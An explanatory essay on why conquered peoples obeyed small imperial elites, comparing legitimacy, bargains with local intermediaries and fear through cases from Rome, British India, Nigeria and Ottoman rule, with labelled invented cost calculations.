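# Legitimacy, local elites and the cost of holding an empire

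## What it costs to rule a conquered people

An empire is a state that rules several peoples on unequal terms, usually after conquest. Rome, the Ottoman Empire, Qing China and the British Empire are examples. In each, a small group of rulers and officials drew taxes, labour or soldiers for generations from a subject population many times its size. There are three main explanations for this. Subjects may have accepted that the ruler had a right to rule. The ruler may have bought off the local notables who could otherwise have led a resistance. Or people may have obeyed because they were afraid and saw no alternative.

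### How few people ran an empire

British India is the usual example. Prime Minister David Lloyd George told the House of Commons in August 1922 that 1,200 British civil servants were governing 315 million people, or one official for about every 260,000 people. Including British police and medical officers brought his total to 2,500, or one for every 126,000.

The men Lloyd George had in mind belonged to the Indian Civil Service, an elite corps that held the key posts and oversaw some 250 districts. A "vast army" of clerks and provincial staff, recruited in India, worked below them, as Ewing notes in *Administering India*. Lloyd George also left out the soldiers. Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* puts the number of Britons in India in 1931 at 168,000, of whom 60,000 served in the army and police, fifteen times the 4,000 in civil government.

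Colonial Africa had more officials per head, though still very few. In *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, Richens (2009) counts barely 3,000 European administrators governing nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies of the late 1930s, or about one for every 30,000 people.

The evidence for Rome is thinner, and the historian Keith Hopkins, who made the best-known estimates, called his own essay speculative. In *Taxes and Trade in the Roman Empire* (1980), he estimated that about 150 administrators of senatorial or equestrian rank (the two upper orders of Roman society) governed the provinces outside Italy in the second century AD. The empire had 50 to 60 million people, or one such official for every 350,000 to 400,000. Southern China in the twelfth century had a population of similar size and 4,000 gentry officials outside the capital, roughly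 one for every 15,000 people. Garnsey and Saller, in *Government without Bureaucracy in the Roman Empire*, give a higher Roman figure of around 350 elite officials, but that figure is for the early third century and includes the city of Rome and Italy. They too conclude that China employed perhaps twenty times as many functionaries relative to its population.

Rome had far more soldiers than officials. Hopkins assumes an army of 300,000, half of them legionaries and half auxiliaries, which is about one soldier for every 180 inhabitants. He puts its cost at over 400 million sesterces a year, about half of a state budget that was probably not much larger than 800 million. Only part of this money went toward holding down the provinces, because much of the army stood on the frontiers, facing outsiders. Rich provinces such as Asia Minor and southern Gaul paid more in tax than the state spent there.

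Headcounts like these are misleading as totals of the people who did the ruling. In *UK Government – did we rule the Empire with 4,000 civil servants?*, the UK's National Archives examined the popular claim that 4,000 officials ran the whole British Empire. After allowing for civil servants outside Whitehall, colonial administrations and the armed forces, its staff judged the figure too low by a factor of around 30. The low numbers do show that the rulers sent few of their own people and that others did the rest of the work.

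They also do not show why anyone obeyed. Lloyd George was sure that Indians accepted the civil servants' orders "willingly, with trust in their judgment", but he was defending the service at the time. Earlier in the same debate, another member, William Joynson-Hicks, had quoted the Indian government's home minister, William Vincent, as saying that district officers were working in "an atmosphere of hostility".

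### Direct rule, indirect rule and legitimacy

Direct rule is government through officials whom the ruler appoints, pays and can dismiss. Indirect rule is government through chiefs, princes, clergy or city councils who had local power of their own. Naseemullah and Staniland (2016), in *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance*, add that the bureaucrats of a directly ruling state have no independent means of coercion. A district officer who quarrels with the government loses his post, but a prince may still have his own troops.

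Naseemullah and Staniland treat direct and indirect rule as ideal types, with several arrangements in between. In British India, princely states ran their own internal affairs and owed allegiance to the Crown. In the tribal areas of the north-west, the government shared authority with local elites and kept special militias. Elsewhere, ordinary British law formally applied, but local strongmen did the coercing.

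An intermediary is a local person or body that passes orders down and taxes up. In most of the Roman Empire, town councillors did this job. As Hopkins reads it, an inscription from Messene in southern Greece, probably of AD 35–44, shows how they did it. Rome levied 100,000 denarii on the town and had no dealings with individual taxpayers. The town added up the declared value of all the property in its territory and divided the tax by that total, which gave a rate of about 1.3 per cent for each owner.

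Co-optation means winning over people who could lead resistance by giving them office, income, rank or protection. In parts of India, the British made the right to tax a district the permanent property of local agents called zamindars, who could sell it or leave it to their heirs. According to *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire*, this created a class with a vested interest in keeping the colonial regime. The zamindars also served as intermediaries, but a ruler can co-opt someone without using him as an intermediary, for example by giving a deposed king a pension.

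Enforcement cost is what a ruler spends on watching, punishing and garrisoning subjects to get a given amount of tax, labour or order. Colonial officials thought about it in much the same way. When Hamilton Grant, governor of India's North-West Frontier Province, reviewed the pay of a tribal militia in 1920, he said he was "averse to giving a penny more than is absolutely necessary".

Legitimacy has a descriptive and a normative sense, both set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). In the descriptive sense, which the German sociologist Max Weber made standard in social science, a ruler is legitimate to the extent that subjects or officials believe he has the right to rule. In the normative sense, he is legitimate only if his power really is justified. People can therefore revere a conqueror who has no good claim to their obedience, or reject a government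 that has one. The descriptive sense is the relevant one for explaining why people obeyed, and calling an empire legitimate in that sense does not imply that its rule was justified.

Philosophers who use "legitimacy" in the normative sense have a separate term, de facto authority, for a ruler who claims the right to rule and gets enough acquiescence for the claim to work. The historical record mostly shows acquiescence, which looks much the same from outside whether it comes from belief, a bargain or fear.

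### A rule of thumb for obedience

A little arithmetic helps to keep the three apart. Suppose that a household owes a tax *t*. If it pays, it loses *t*. If it keeps the money, there is a chance *p* that someone checks, and in that case it loses *F*, which stands for everything that detection costs it, the unpaid tax included. The household may also feel that it ought to pay. Call the strength of that feeling *m*, measured as the sum it would give up rather than fail in its duty. It will pay when

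*pF* + *m* ≥ *t*

Checks cost money, so the ruler wants to check as few households as possible. The lowest probability of a check at which people still pay is *p* = (*t* − *m*) / *F*. The total cost of enforcement is *p* times the number of households times the cost of one check.

In an invented example, 1 million households each owe a tax of 10, and checking one household costs 20. The tax should bring in 10 million, but checking everybody would cost 20 million, so the ruler has to rely on the threat of a check. If the penalty for not paying is 40, a household that feels no duty to pay will do so only if the chance of a check is at least 25 per cent, because a quarter of 40 is 10, the tax owed. The ruler must therefore make 250,000 checks, which cost 5 million, half of the revenue.

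| Invented case | Share of households checked | Cost of checks | Chief's share | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 40, no felt duty | 25% | 5 million | none | 5 million |
| Penalty 40, felt duty worth 6 | 10% | 2 million | none | 8 million |
| Penalty 200, no felt duty | 5% | 1 million | none | 9 million |
| Penalty 40, no felt duty, a chief checks at 5 each and keeps 15% of the tax | 25% | 1.25 million | 1.5 million | 7.25 million |

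If subjects feel a duty worth 6, the cost of ruling them falls from 5 million to 2 million a year. The ruler could therefore spend up to 3 million a year on things that produce this feeling, such as fair courts or respect for local religion, and be no worse off.

Ruling through the chief is cheaper for a different reason. He lives there and knows whose harvest was good, so a check costs him 5 where it would cost an outsider 20. Including the chief's cut, this costs the ruler 2.75 million, a little over half of what ruling alone would cost. Each check the chief takes over saves 15 and his cut is 1.5 million, so employing him saves money only if more than 100,000 households, or 10 per cent, need checking. Employing him saves nothing where subjects already feel a duty worth 6.

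Harsh punishment reduces the cost most. Raising the penalty from 40 to 200 cuts the cost to 1 million, even without a chief or any feeling of duty. It also makes that feeling less valuable, since a felt duty worth 6 saves 3 million when the penalty is 40 but only 600,000 when it is 200. On these numbers, a ruler who can punish without limit has little reason to care what his subjects think of him.

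### Why terror looks cheaper than it is

The calculation assumes that each household either pays or hides the money, but households can also leave. In the terror case the ruler clears 9 from every household that stays, so if one in nine leaves, he is left with 8 million, the same as the milder ruler whose subjects feel some duty. How easily people can leave depends on the land around them and on who else would take them in, and the formula includes neither.

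This calculation also leaves out revolt, because it assumes that each household decides separately whether to pay. As long as everybody pays, the ruler with the penalty of 200 never has to inflict it, and the 1 million pays only for inspections. If a whole district refuses together, he needs enough force to punish thousands of households at once, and he has to maintain that force in quiet years too. The staffing figures for India also leave out this force. The 1,200 civil servants could govern as they did partly because there were 60,000 Britons in the army and police.

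The sum also assumes that inspectors report what they find. An inspector who catches a household facing a penalty of 200 can ask for a bribe of nearly that much to keep quiet, and a harsher penalty lets him ask for more. A ruler who depends on terror must therefore either have loyal enforcers or pay a second set of people to watch the first. Hopkins quotes a petition to the emperor from tenants on an imperial estate in Roman North Africa. They complained that the emperor's agent was in league with the man who leased the estate, at the treasury's expense, and had sent in soldiers who seized some of them and beat others with rods. By their account, the soldiers were serving the leaseholder's interests.

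The last omission is damage to the producers. A penalty of 200 is twenty years' tax, and a peasant household is unlikely to have it. Beyond what the household can pay, the penalty has to come out of its livestock, its seed corn or the taxpayer's body. Hopkins's estimates for Rome assume that a quarter of each grain crop was kept for seed, so an official who seized the seed would also be taking away the crop that would pay the next year's tax.

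The cheaper-looking bargain with the chief also has hidden costs, since his 15 per cent is only the share that the ruler knows about. Hopkins expected that Roman tax collectors took substantially more from peasants than they passed on. He also thought that poorer peasants paid more than their share, because the councillors who divided up the tax were landowners. The government could not easily raise more, since any increase threatened the privileges of the men who collected it. Replacing them with salaried officials is also risky, because, as Crooks and Parsons argue in *Empires and Bureaucracy in World History*, trying to rule directly alienates the elites who made imperial rule possible.

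The three explanations of imperial rule differ over which term in the formula matters most. Those who stress legitimacy point to *m*, the felt duty, which some of them treat as conditional. The political scientist Margaret Levi's "quasi-voluntary compliance", for example, is obedience that people give willingly as long as the ruler keeps its commitments and makes others comply too. Those who think empires rest on bargains with local elites emphasize the price of a check and who does the checking. Those who think fear is enough emphasize *pF* and the absence of anywhere better to go.

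A ruler may use all of them, each on different people. Gerschewski, in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, argues that autocracies try to legitimise their rule to ordinary citizens, repress the opposition and co-opt potential rivals within the elite. If empires worked the same way, the peasant, the chief and the soldier in one province may each have had a different reason to obey.

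## The view that legitimacy makes lasting rule affordable

The main argument for legitimacy is that it lowers the cost of rule. Its defenders accept that fear and money can produce obedience, but they argue that a ruler who relies on these alone must keep paying for both, whereas people who believe in his right to rule obey partly of their own accord. Weber gave the argument its classic form, starting with the ruler's own officials.

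### Weber's three grounds of authority

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined *Herrschaft* as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. Officials and soldiers may obey from habit, from affection for their leader, for the sake of an ideal or for material gain. Weber thought that obedience based on material gain alone was unstable, and that even all these motives together were too unreliable to sustain a system of rule. Rule normally also rests on a belief that the ruler has the right to command. Generalising from experience, without a count of cases, he added that every system of authority tries to cultivate this belief.

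He distinguished three grounds for it. Under legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office, within the limits set by the rules. Under traditional authority, they obey a person whose position custom has made sacred, such as a hereditary prince, and custom binds him too. Under charismatic authority, they obey out of devotion to someone who seems to have exceptional powers, such as a prophet or a war leader. Real governments mix the three. In British India, district officers held their power under statute and the princes held theirs by descent.

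The basis of a ruler's legitimacy determines what he has to keep doing. A charismatic leader who goes too long without success is likely to lose his following. One of Weber's examples is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after floods and droughts because they cast doubt on his standing as Son of Heaven.

Weber allowed that rule by force can survive, since people may fake their loyalty, or submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative. On Weber's account, a ruler whose guards share his interests and whose subjects are helpless can drop even the pretence of a right to rule, though his authority over the guards still needs some basis of its own. The political theorist Xavier Marquez goes further and doubts that belief in legitimacy explains much obedience at all.

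The felt duty *m* in the rule of thumb for obedience therefore matters first of all in the inspector. An inspector who thinks the tax rightfully belongs to the emperor costs more to bribe and needs fewer people watching him.

### Levi's predatory ruler

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Levi reached a similar conclusion from the much more cynical premise that rulers are predatory, meaning they take as much revenue as they can. Three things limit how much they can take.

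Bargaining power depends on who controls what the other side needs. A king who needs loans from merchants or cavalry from nobles has to give them something in return, perhaps lower taxes or a say in how he spends the money. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* applies this reasoning to early states, tracing their form largely to bargains between rulers and taxpayers.

The second limit is transaction costs, which include negotiating a tax, finding out what people own, collecting the money and catching evaders. A ruler may do better with a tax that brings in less but is easy to collect. Rome's levy on Messene is an example, since the town did all the assessing. *A predatory democracy* finds that classical Athens also kept these costs down through its choice of taxes and the way it organised them.

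The last limit is the ruler's time horizon. Suppose that a province yields 10 million a year at a rate the peasants can bear. By seizing seed and livestock, the ruler could take 30 million this year but only 6 million in every later year. Let *d* be what he would give today for 1 due next year. Moderation pays if

10 / (1 − *d*) > 30 + 6*d* / (1 − *d*)

which holds when *d* is above five-sixths, or about 0.83. A governor with a one-in-five chance of losing the province each year has a *d* of 0.8 at most, so he does better to plunder it. A dynasty whose yearly risk is one in twenty can have a *d* of 0.95, and should hold back. Republican Rome, one of Levi's cases, sold the right to collect some provincial taxes to private companies on five-year contracts. Such a company had little reason to care what state it left the taxpayers in.

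Nothing in this theory requires the ruler to be kind. He looks for willing taxpayers because they lower his transaction costs.

### How willing payment unravels

In Levi's account, quasi-voluntary compliance lasts only as long as the ruler keeps his promises and other people pay too. Levi and Sacks (2007), in *Legitimating Beliefs*, add that the ruler must be competent and treat people fairly by local standards. People who see their neighbours evading will evade too, to avoid being "the sucker".

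Their examples of broken bargains come mostly from Africa after independence. In 1985 a resident of Dar es Salaam told a newspaper that people had "seen nothing" for their development levy and complained of a dirty city and of hospitals without soap or mosquito nets. Twelve years later, a crowd at a market in Moshi, also in Tanzania, attacked more than twenty council workers who were looking for people who had not paid the same levy, and hurt eight of them.

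Willing payment can be fragile because it depends on whether other people pay. In the invented province from the earlier calculation, the tax is 10, the penalty is 40, and each of the million households costs 20 to check. Suppose the felt duty is worth 6 only when everybody else paid last year, and shrinks in proportion when fewer did. If the ruler checks 13 per cent of households, the expected penalty is 5.2, so a household will pay as long as its felt duty is worth at least 4.8, which requires at least four-fifths of the others to have paid last year.

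Then a bad harvest stops a quarter of the households from paying. The felt duty falls to 4.5, the total comes to 9.7, and the next year nobody pays. To restart payment, the ruler has to check 25 per cent of households, which costs 5 million instead of 2.6 million. In a real province households would differ, and the collapse would take longer. Restoring willing payment would still cost more than maintaining it, and the ruler would need the extra inspectors when he had no revenue to pay them.

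Levi and Sacks describe a similar spiral in tax collection. Poor services make people less willing to pay taxes, so revenue falls, and officials' salaries fall with it. The officials then start taking bribes, which makes taxpayers even less willing to pay. A government that performs well can start the opposite cycle, in which more revenue pays for better services. Empires start at a disadvantage because people with no say in setting a tax may regard it as tribute.

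### Felt obligation and actual payment

*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) distinguishes value-based legitimacy, the sense that one ought to obey, from behavioural legitimacy, which is actual compliance. In their model, trustworthy government and fair procedures produce the sense of obligation, which in turn produces compliance.

Levi and colleagues tested the first step with the 2005 Afrobarometer, a face-to-face survey of more than 23,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. The paper gives the number of countries as 18 in its text and 17 in its tables. Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department "always" has the right to make people pay, and answered similar questions about the police and the courts. The researchers then estimated how the chance of agreeing changed with people's opinions of their government, holding age,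 possessions and other characteristics at their averages.

| | Tax department | Police | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average respondent accepts its authority | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| Change if the household never went short of food | +2.9 points | no clear effect | +2.4 points |
| Change if government seems honest and able to enforce the law | +16 points | +16 points | +20 points |
| Change if government seems to treat people fairly | +11 points | +7.9 points | +6.2 points |

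Fairness raised acceptance by an average of 8.4 points, based on these three figures, though one passage of the paper gives 5.84. Competence had about twice that effect.

The competence result is weaker evidence for legitimacy than it appears. The measure combines a belief that officials are honest with a belief that the state will catch evaders and criminals, and the second could reflect fear as easily as respect. The survey also covers only one point in time, so people who already accepted the government may have judged it more kindly. Above all, Levi and colleagues had no data on whether anyone paid. Their results support a link from good government to felt obligation, but they don't test whether obligation leads to payment, which is the link that would save a ruler money. The respondents were also judging the governments of independent states, not foreign conquerors.

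Levi has since weakened her claim. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) cites later research in which people's expectations explained their trust in government better than the quality of the services they received. Badly served rural populations often trusted the government more than better-served people did. She now treats trustworthiness as at best a necessary condition for legitimacy, and distinguishes three kinds of people who obey. Those who think the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion. Those who think it trustworthy but not legitimate comply if it makes free-riders comply too. Those who think it both trustworthy and legitimate comply without coercion or assurance that others will comply.

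The last group is the most valuable to a ruler, because its members keep obeying when their neighbours stop paying. According to Levi, good services alone do not create such obedience, and people also need a justification for the government's power that fits moral principles they already hold. She limits her argument mainly to democracies and notes that monarchies and theocracies may have a claim to legitimacy even when they deliver very little. Most empires were monarchies, so the source of their justifications matters a good deal.

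### Clergy, divine law and civilising missions

For much of history, rulers drew their legitimacy from religion. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England challenged Philip of Valois, his rival for the French throne, to prove himself a true king by facing hungry lions or healing the sick. Few rulers offered such tests, and most relied on clergy to tell subjects that God had approved of their ruler.

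In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) treat clergy, like military and secular authorities, as agents a ruler can use to obtain legitimacy. According to Bisin, Rubin and colleagues, the clergy support a belief that subjects have a moral duty to obey, and receive political power in return.

A ruler who depends on such agents also has to protect their influence. The Ottomans took up firearms quickly but waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters. *Guns and Books* (2009), by the same economists, argues that firearms spread quickly because they increased the ruler's net revenue and made revolt less promising. Printing threatened the religious authorities, and losing their support would have reduced the ruler's revenue. He allowed it in the eighteenth century, after other sources of legitimacy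 had emerged. In Europe, the church's role in legitimating rulers had weakened more than a century before the press appeared, so rulers there had little reason to block it.

This explains two opposite decisions by a single motive, which counts in its favour. But it rests largely on a comparison between one empire and one continent, and weak demand for printed books might account for some of the delay. If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the empire gave up economic growth for legitimacy, a loss that would never have appeared in its accounts.

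Religion can also help subjects resist a ruler. *Missing Discussions* (2023) models a society in which divine law fixes some policies, for example a 10 per cent tax on certain goods. If the ruler demands 15 per cent, every believer can see that he has broken the law, which makes it easier for them to act together. Divine law may set far fewer rules for how he spends the money, so he has more freedom there. In an empire, subjects may also follow several religions, and a blessing from the conqueror's clergy means little to people of another faith.

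Modern colonial powers often justified their rule as a civilising mission, claiming that it would improve the people under it. In *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine*, the sociologist Michael Hechter (2021) dismisses this as a motive and says that alien rulers take territory for their own purposes, whatever they claim. The doctrine may still have had an effect, because if Weber was right about staff, it mattered whether district officers believed in it, even if no peasants did.

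### Can foreign rulers become legitimate?

Hechter (2013), in *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, defines alien rule as the government of one or more culturally distinct groups by people from another group. This includes colonies, military occupations, and states in which a minority nation regards its rulers as foreign. In the *Conclusion* (2014) of his book *Alien Rule*, he traces the modern objection to alien rule back to liberal ideas that grew from the seventeenth century onwards and later turned into a right of whole nations to govern themselves. A Roman provincial may therefore have minded a foreign emperor less than a Korean minded a Japanese governor-general.

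Hechter's main claim in *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015) is that alien rule can become legitimate if it is effective and fair. He calls government effective when people have access to a growing economy and to public services that suit their culture, and fair when rulers follow just procedures. Being foreign may still put rulers at a disadvantage, and Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (2016), set out to isolate this effect in the laboratory.

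His best-known comparison is between Taiwan and Korea under Japanese rule. Japan took Taiwan from Qing China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. It ruled both until 1945 and met more nationalist resistance in Korea. *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009) explains the difference through the supply of people willing to join a nationalist movement and the demand for self-determination. In Hechter's theory, fairer and more effective government should reduce that demand.

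The great merit of the comparison is that it holds the coloniser constant, but the two colonies differed in other ways. Korea had been a kingdom under its own dynasty for more than five hundred years, while Taiwan had been an outlying possession of the Qing. Koreans had a state to restore and an elite that had lost its place in that state. They might have resisted more even if Japan had governed both colonies equally well.

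Foreigners governed well for decades through the Chinese Maritime Customs Service. From the mid-nineteenth century, its foreign senior staff collected duties on overseas trade for the Chinese government, and the service also ran lighthouses and harbours. Hechter credits it with propping up a shaky Qing regime and then the republic, until 1949. Medieval Genoa went further and brought in an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern the city. Belonging to none of its feuding clans helped him to be fair, and Hechter credits the institution with more than a century of higher growth.

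In both cases the foreigners worked for a local government that could in principle have dismissed them, an option conquered peoples don't have. The customs service and the *podestà* show that foreigners can be competent and impartial, and that local elites will accept them when they are. It is harder to tell whether people would also accept a conqueror who behaved equally well, because few conquerors have tried.

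### Why rulers who could govern well often do not

Fair government may make rule cheaper, yet many empires governed badly. Hechter argues that this is because rulers usually do not benefit from governing a conquered territory well. He names two situations in which they do: when the territory is valuable and can credibly threaten to secede, and when its prosperity makes the ruler's own country richer. Otherwise, alien rulers are at best indifferent to their subjects and more often exploit them. Occupiers who do not expect to stay have even less reason to build goodwill among the population.

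Levi's three limits lead to the same answer. A ruler with a short time horizon will not wait for trust to build, and a ruler whose subjects have no bargaining power has little need for it. If fair courts and honest officials cost 4 million a year in the invented province and save only 3 million, a ruler who cares only about revenue will do without them, even if he understands the theory.

Hechter applies this to the Irish famine of 1845–50 and the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33. The British and Soviet governments both let food exports continue while peasants starved. The Soviet government sent some relief to Ukraine, but far too little to prevent mass deaths. During the Napoleonic Wars, fear of a French landing in Ireland had given the British government a reason to care about Irish loyalty, but that fear had faded by the 1840s. Hechter argues that a native government might have done more, but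 adds that native rulers can also choose ruinous policies.

The reply is plausible, but it narrows the theory. It implies that legitimacy is worth pursuing for some rulers in some places, and that others may do better without it. Hechter expects exploitative alien rule to meet resistance "at some point", but in Ireland that point came late. About a million people died in the famine, and most of Ireland remained under British rule for another seventy years.

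## The view that empires rest on bargains with local elites

Ireland stayed under British rule for decades after the famine, so a ruler can evidently last a long time without treating his subjects well. Those who explain empires by bargains with local elites think the opinion of most subjects matters little. In their view, a ruler needs the obedience of a few thousand notables, such as chiefs, landlords and town councillors, whose own people already obey them and who can get everyone else to obey the ruler.

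### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson gave this view its best-known modern form in a 1972 essay. He asked how a "handful of European pro-consuls" had managed to manipulate the societies of Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave. His answer to both questions was collaboration, meaning that local people worked with the imperial power for their own reasons. According to *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, Robinson held that collaborators helped to create empires, then preserve them and eventually dissolve them. *Informal Empire* notes that he also applied the idea to informal empire, in which a foreign power dominates a country without annexing it.

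Local elites could demand a lot in return for their cooperation, especially early on. In the late eighteenth century, the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a formally independent state in southern India, regarded British envoys as possible clients. They had to adopt Indo-Persian forms of diplomacy, and he would cooperate only if Britain supplied troops that he could use against his Indian rivals.

Bührer and colleagues think Robinson paid too much attention to elites and high politics. They also dislike the word "collaboration", which implies treason to nations that often did not yet exist. They prefer "cooperation", but warn that it can make exploitation sound friendly. When cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it by violence, and many of the declarations of consent that European agents brought home were coerced. A chief weighing an offer also had to consider what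 would happen if he refused, so an account of empire based on bargains still has to include some role for fear.

### What Lugard offered the emirs

Frederick Lugard, who governed Nigeria for Britain, made the classic case for indirect rule in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (Lugard 1926, first published in 1922). He drew mainly on the Muslim emirates of Northern Nigeria, whose Fulani rulers were conquerors themselves. The British defeated them but kept them in office.

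Each emir's headmen assessed and collected the tax and paid it into a local treasury. In the larger, more organised communities, the treasury kept half and sent the rest to the colonial government. The half it kept paid the emir and his judges, police and headmen, and any surplus went on roads, schools and dispensaries. The colonial government also protected the emir. A British court could punish intrigue against him as a crime, and the government would send troops if his unarmed police could not keep order.

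In return, the British got revenue and order without having to staff every village. They also expected early warning of trouble. Lugard reasoned that an emir would hear of any disaffection and want to report it, because a revolt against the British would overthrow him too. Because the emir's own men collected the tax, taxpayers saw it as their own ruler's tax. The British were therefore relying on whatever duty people felt towards the emir. To that extent, the bargain view also depends on legitimacy, but the intermediary's rather than the empire's.

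Lugard limited the emirs' powers so that they could not use their position against him. They could not raise armed forces or impose taxes of their own, and any rules they made needed the governor's approval. The governor also confirmed each successor and could depose an emir for misrule. In Lugard's words, a chief had "no right to place and power" unless he served the state.

Half the tax was a generous share, but giving it to a chief could still save a ruler money. In the invented province from the earlier calculation, the tax brings in 10 million, and a ruler working alone, with no sense of duty among his subjects to help him, clears 5 million after paying for the checks. He also clears 5 million if he gives a chief half the tax and the chief pays for the checks. But the chief's half also has to cover courts, prisons and roads, which the ruler would otherwise pay for himself. French politicians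 saw the same advantage. Jules Ferry told the Chamber of Deputies in 1884 that keeping Tunisia's Ottoman bey on his throne spared the French budget the burden of an administration, in a speech quoted in *Colonial Approaches to Governance in the Periphery* (Lawrence 2016).

### Why chiefs seldom rebelled together

A ruler who depends on a few thousand notables would be in serious danger if they united, but they seldom do. To explain why, the sociologist Karen Barkey (2008), in *An Imperial Model*, describes empire as a hub with spokes, in which the centre negotiates a separate arrangement with the elite of each territory and the territories have few ties to one another. Her main case is the Ottoman Empire, but Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, treat separate contracts and rule through intermediaries as defining features of empires in general.

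Separate contracts give the elites different grievances. A prince who pays a fixed tribute has no stake in his neighbour's quarrel over the land tax. The ruler can also make them compete for his favour. In a comment on Farrell's blog post *Cooley on Nexon/Wright on Empires* (2007), Nexon gives the example of the Romans, who exploited cities' rivalry over status. He points out that dividing subjects in this way need not involve much coercion.

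The lack of ties matters even when every chief has the same grievance. Suppose an empire consists of ten provinces like the invented one. Each chief receives 5.5 million a year, 1.5 million from the tax and 4 million from his estate. If he won independence, he would keep his estate and the whole tax, less 1.25 million for checks, giving him 12.75 million a year. If he rebelled and lost, he would forfeit everything. Rebellion is therefore worth the risk only if his chance of winning is above 5.5 / 12.75, or about 43 per cent.

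Suppose an empire has ten provinces, each with its own chief, and the ruler's army can defeat any three at once but not four. A chief who cannot consult the other nine has to guess what they will do. If he thinks each has an independent one-in-five chance of rising, the chance that at least three will join him is only about 26 per cent, and he stays loyal. If he can meet three of them and they trust one another, the four are certain to win. The empire can therefore survive even if all ten chiefs want independence, because they have no safe way to arrange a joint revolt.

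Religion could connect subject groups that otherwise had few ties to one another. Lugard saw that by supporting Muslim emirs the British were encouraging the spread of Islam, and he worried about religious movements that crossed political frontiers. Nexon and Wright point to another weakness. The ruler has to justify different bargains to different audiences, and a concession that satisfies one group may offend another that hears about it.

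### Where conquerors found a working state

A ruler can make this sort of bargain only with someone able to deliver, and a king with judges and tax collectors can deliver far more territory than a village elder can. The political scientist John Gerring and his co-authors built a general theory on this point in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011). They argue that, other things being equal, the more centralised the weaker territory already is, the more indirectly the stronger power will rule it. They tested the theory on patterns of rule in the age of imperialism and on present-day states, and concluded that prior centralisation has an important and persistent effect.

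Naseemullah and Staniland object that the colonial test relies heavily on country-level figures, whereas British practice varied within countries. They call the indirect forms of British rule suzerain rule (the princely states), hybrid rule (the shared authority of the tribal areas) and de jure rule (local strongmen under nominal British law).

Punjab had more than one of these forms of rule. After annexing it in 1849, the British governed its farming districts partly by direct and partly by de jure rule and its tribal areas by hybrid rule, all under a single provincial administration until 1901. This fits poorly with Gerring's theory. The farming districts had belonged to the Sikh kingdom, a working state with an army and a tax system, yet the British ruled them more directly than the tribal areas, which had much less of a state. Naseemullah and Staniland explain such differences by what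 the government wanted from each place, whether revenue, a secure frontier or an end to local resistance, and by its reluctance to spend money. Prior centralisation may still matter on average, since it determines which bargains are available, though not whether the ruler will want one.

### What the intermediary costs

Colonial intermediaries, like Roman ones, could take more than their agreed share of the revenue. When the new tax began in Nigeria, the proceeds did not cover the chiefs' salaries. Later, without a heavier burden on taxpayers, the richer emirates ran surpluses, and by 1919 their reserve funds held £486,654. Lugard attributed this to better assessment, more honest collection and growing prosperity. If he was right that collection had become more honest, a good deal of the money collected earlier had not been reaching the treasury.

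The intermediary also controls what the ruler hears. Lugard argued that an emir would report disaffection. That holds when the unrest threatens both the emir and the British and the emir did not cause it. If his own extortion caused it, he has every reason to keep quiet. Lugard admitted that only the "ceaseless vigilance" of British staff prevented oppression of the peasantry.

District officers were responsible for that vigilance. In British Africa, an officer typically oversaw about 50,000 people and spent at least a couple of months a year touring among them, according to *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire*, by the economist Roger Myerson. If disorder broke out, his superiors would ask whether he had toured enough. The government moved officers to new districts every few years, partly so that people could complain about one officer to the next. Indirect rule thus reduced the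 number of officials needed to keep watch, but the empire still had to pay for some.

Finally, an intermediary may change sides. Ghulam Husain Khan came from a family that had served the Mughal emperors and the nawabs, or governors, of Bengal. In the 1770s he offered his services to the British, although he thought their officials were misgoverning Bengal and draining its wealth. Bührer and colleagues count him among those who knew the new rulers would make life worse for ordinary people. His choice helped the British, but officials who change sides in this way may also leave their new rulers if that empire declines.

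Removing local intermediaries carried its own risks. Bührer and colleagues argue that replacing chiefs with colonial bureaucracies was one of the main causes of decolonisation, because the state lost touch with its subjects. Interfering with chiefs could also be dangerous. Popular opinion blamed the Sierra Leone rising of the late 1890s on a new hut tax, but Lugard thought its deeper causes were misconduct by the government's own police and the government's attempts to stop misrule by the inland chiefs.

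### Did colonial backing turn chiefs into despots?

Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist, argued in 1996 that indirect rule corrupted the authority it claimed to preserve. Councils and kin groups had checked the power of many African chiefs. Once a chief had the colonial state behind him, he answered to the district officer and no longer needed his people's consent. Mamdani called the result "decentralized despotism" and compared the chief's authority to "a clenched fist". He and Gerring differ partly over cause and effect. According to Lawrence, Gerring thinks that elites became intermediaries because they were already powerful, while Mamdani thinks that the role gave them their power. Lawrence finds cases of both.

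*African Chiefs*, a study of West Africa, gives an economic version of the charge. Before colonial rule, chiefs competed with one another to govern and lived on the revenue from governing, so they had reason to keep their people content. British rule reduced the competition and protected the chiefs from financial failure. By the end of the colonial period, corruption and extortion by chiefs were widespread.

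Sierra Leone fits this account well. *Indirect Rule and State Weakness in Africa* (Acemoglu, Chaves and colleagues, 2014) argues that the country's chiefs, who were largely unaccountable to local people, could enrich themselves and provide few public services. The chiefs also controlled access to land, formed the country's first political party and dominated the state at independence in 1961. A 2009 law confirmed the chieftaincy in its late colonial form. Some scholars see the country's civil war as partly a revolt by alienated young people against this system. Sierra Leoneans suffered most of this harm after the British had left, so the British had little reason to take it into account.

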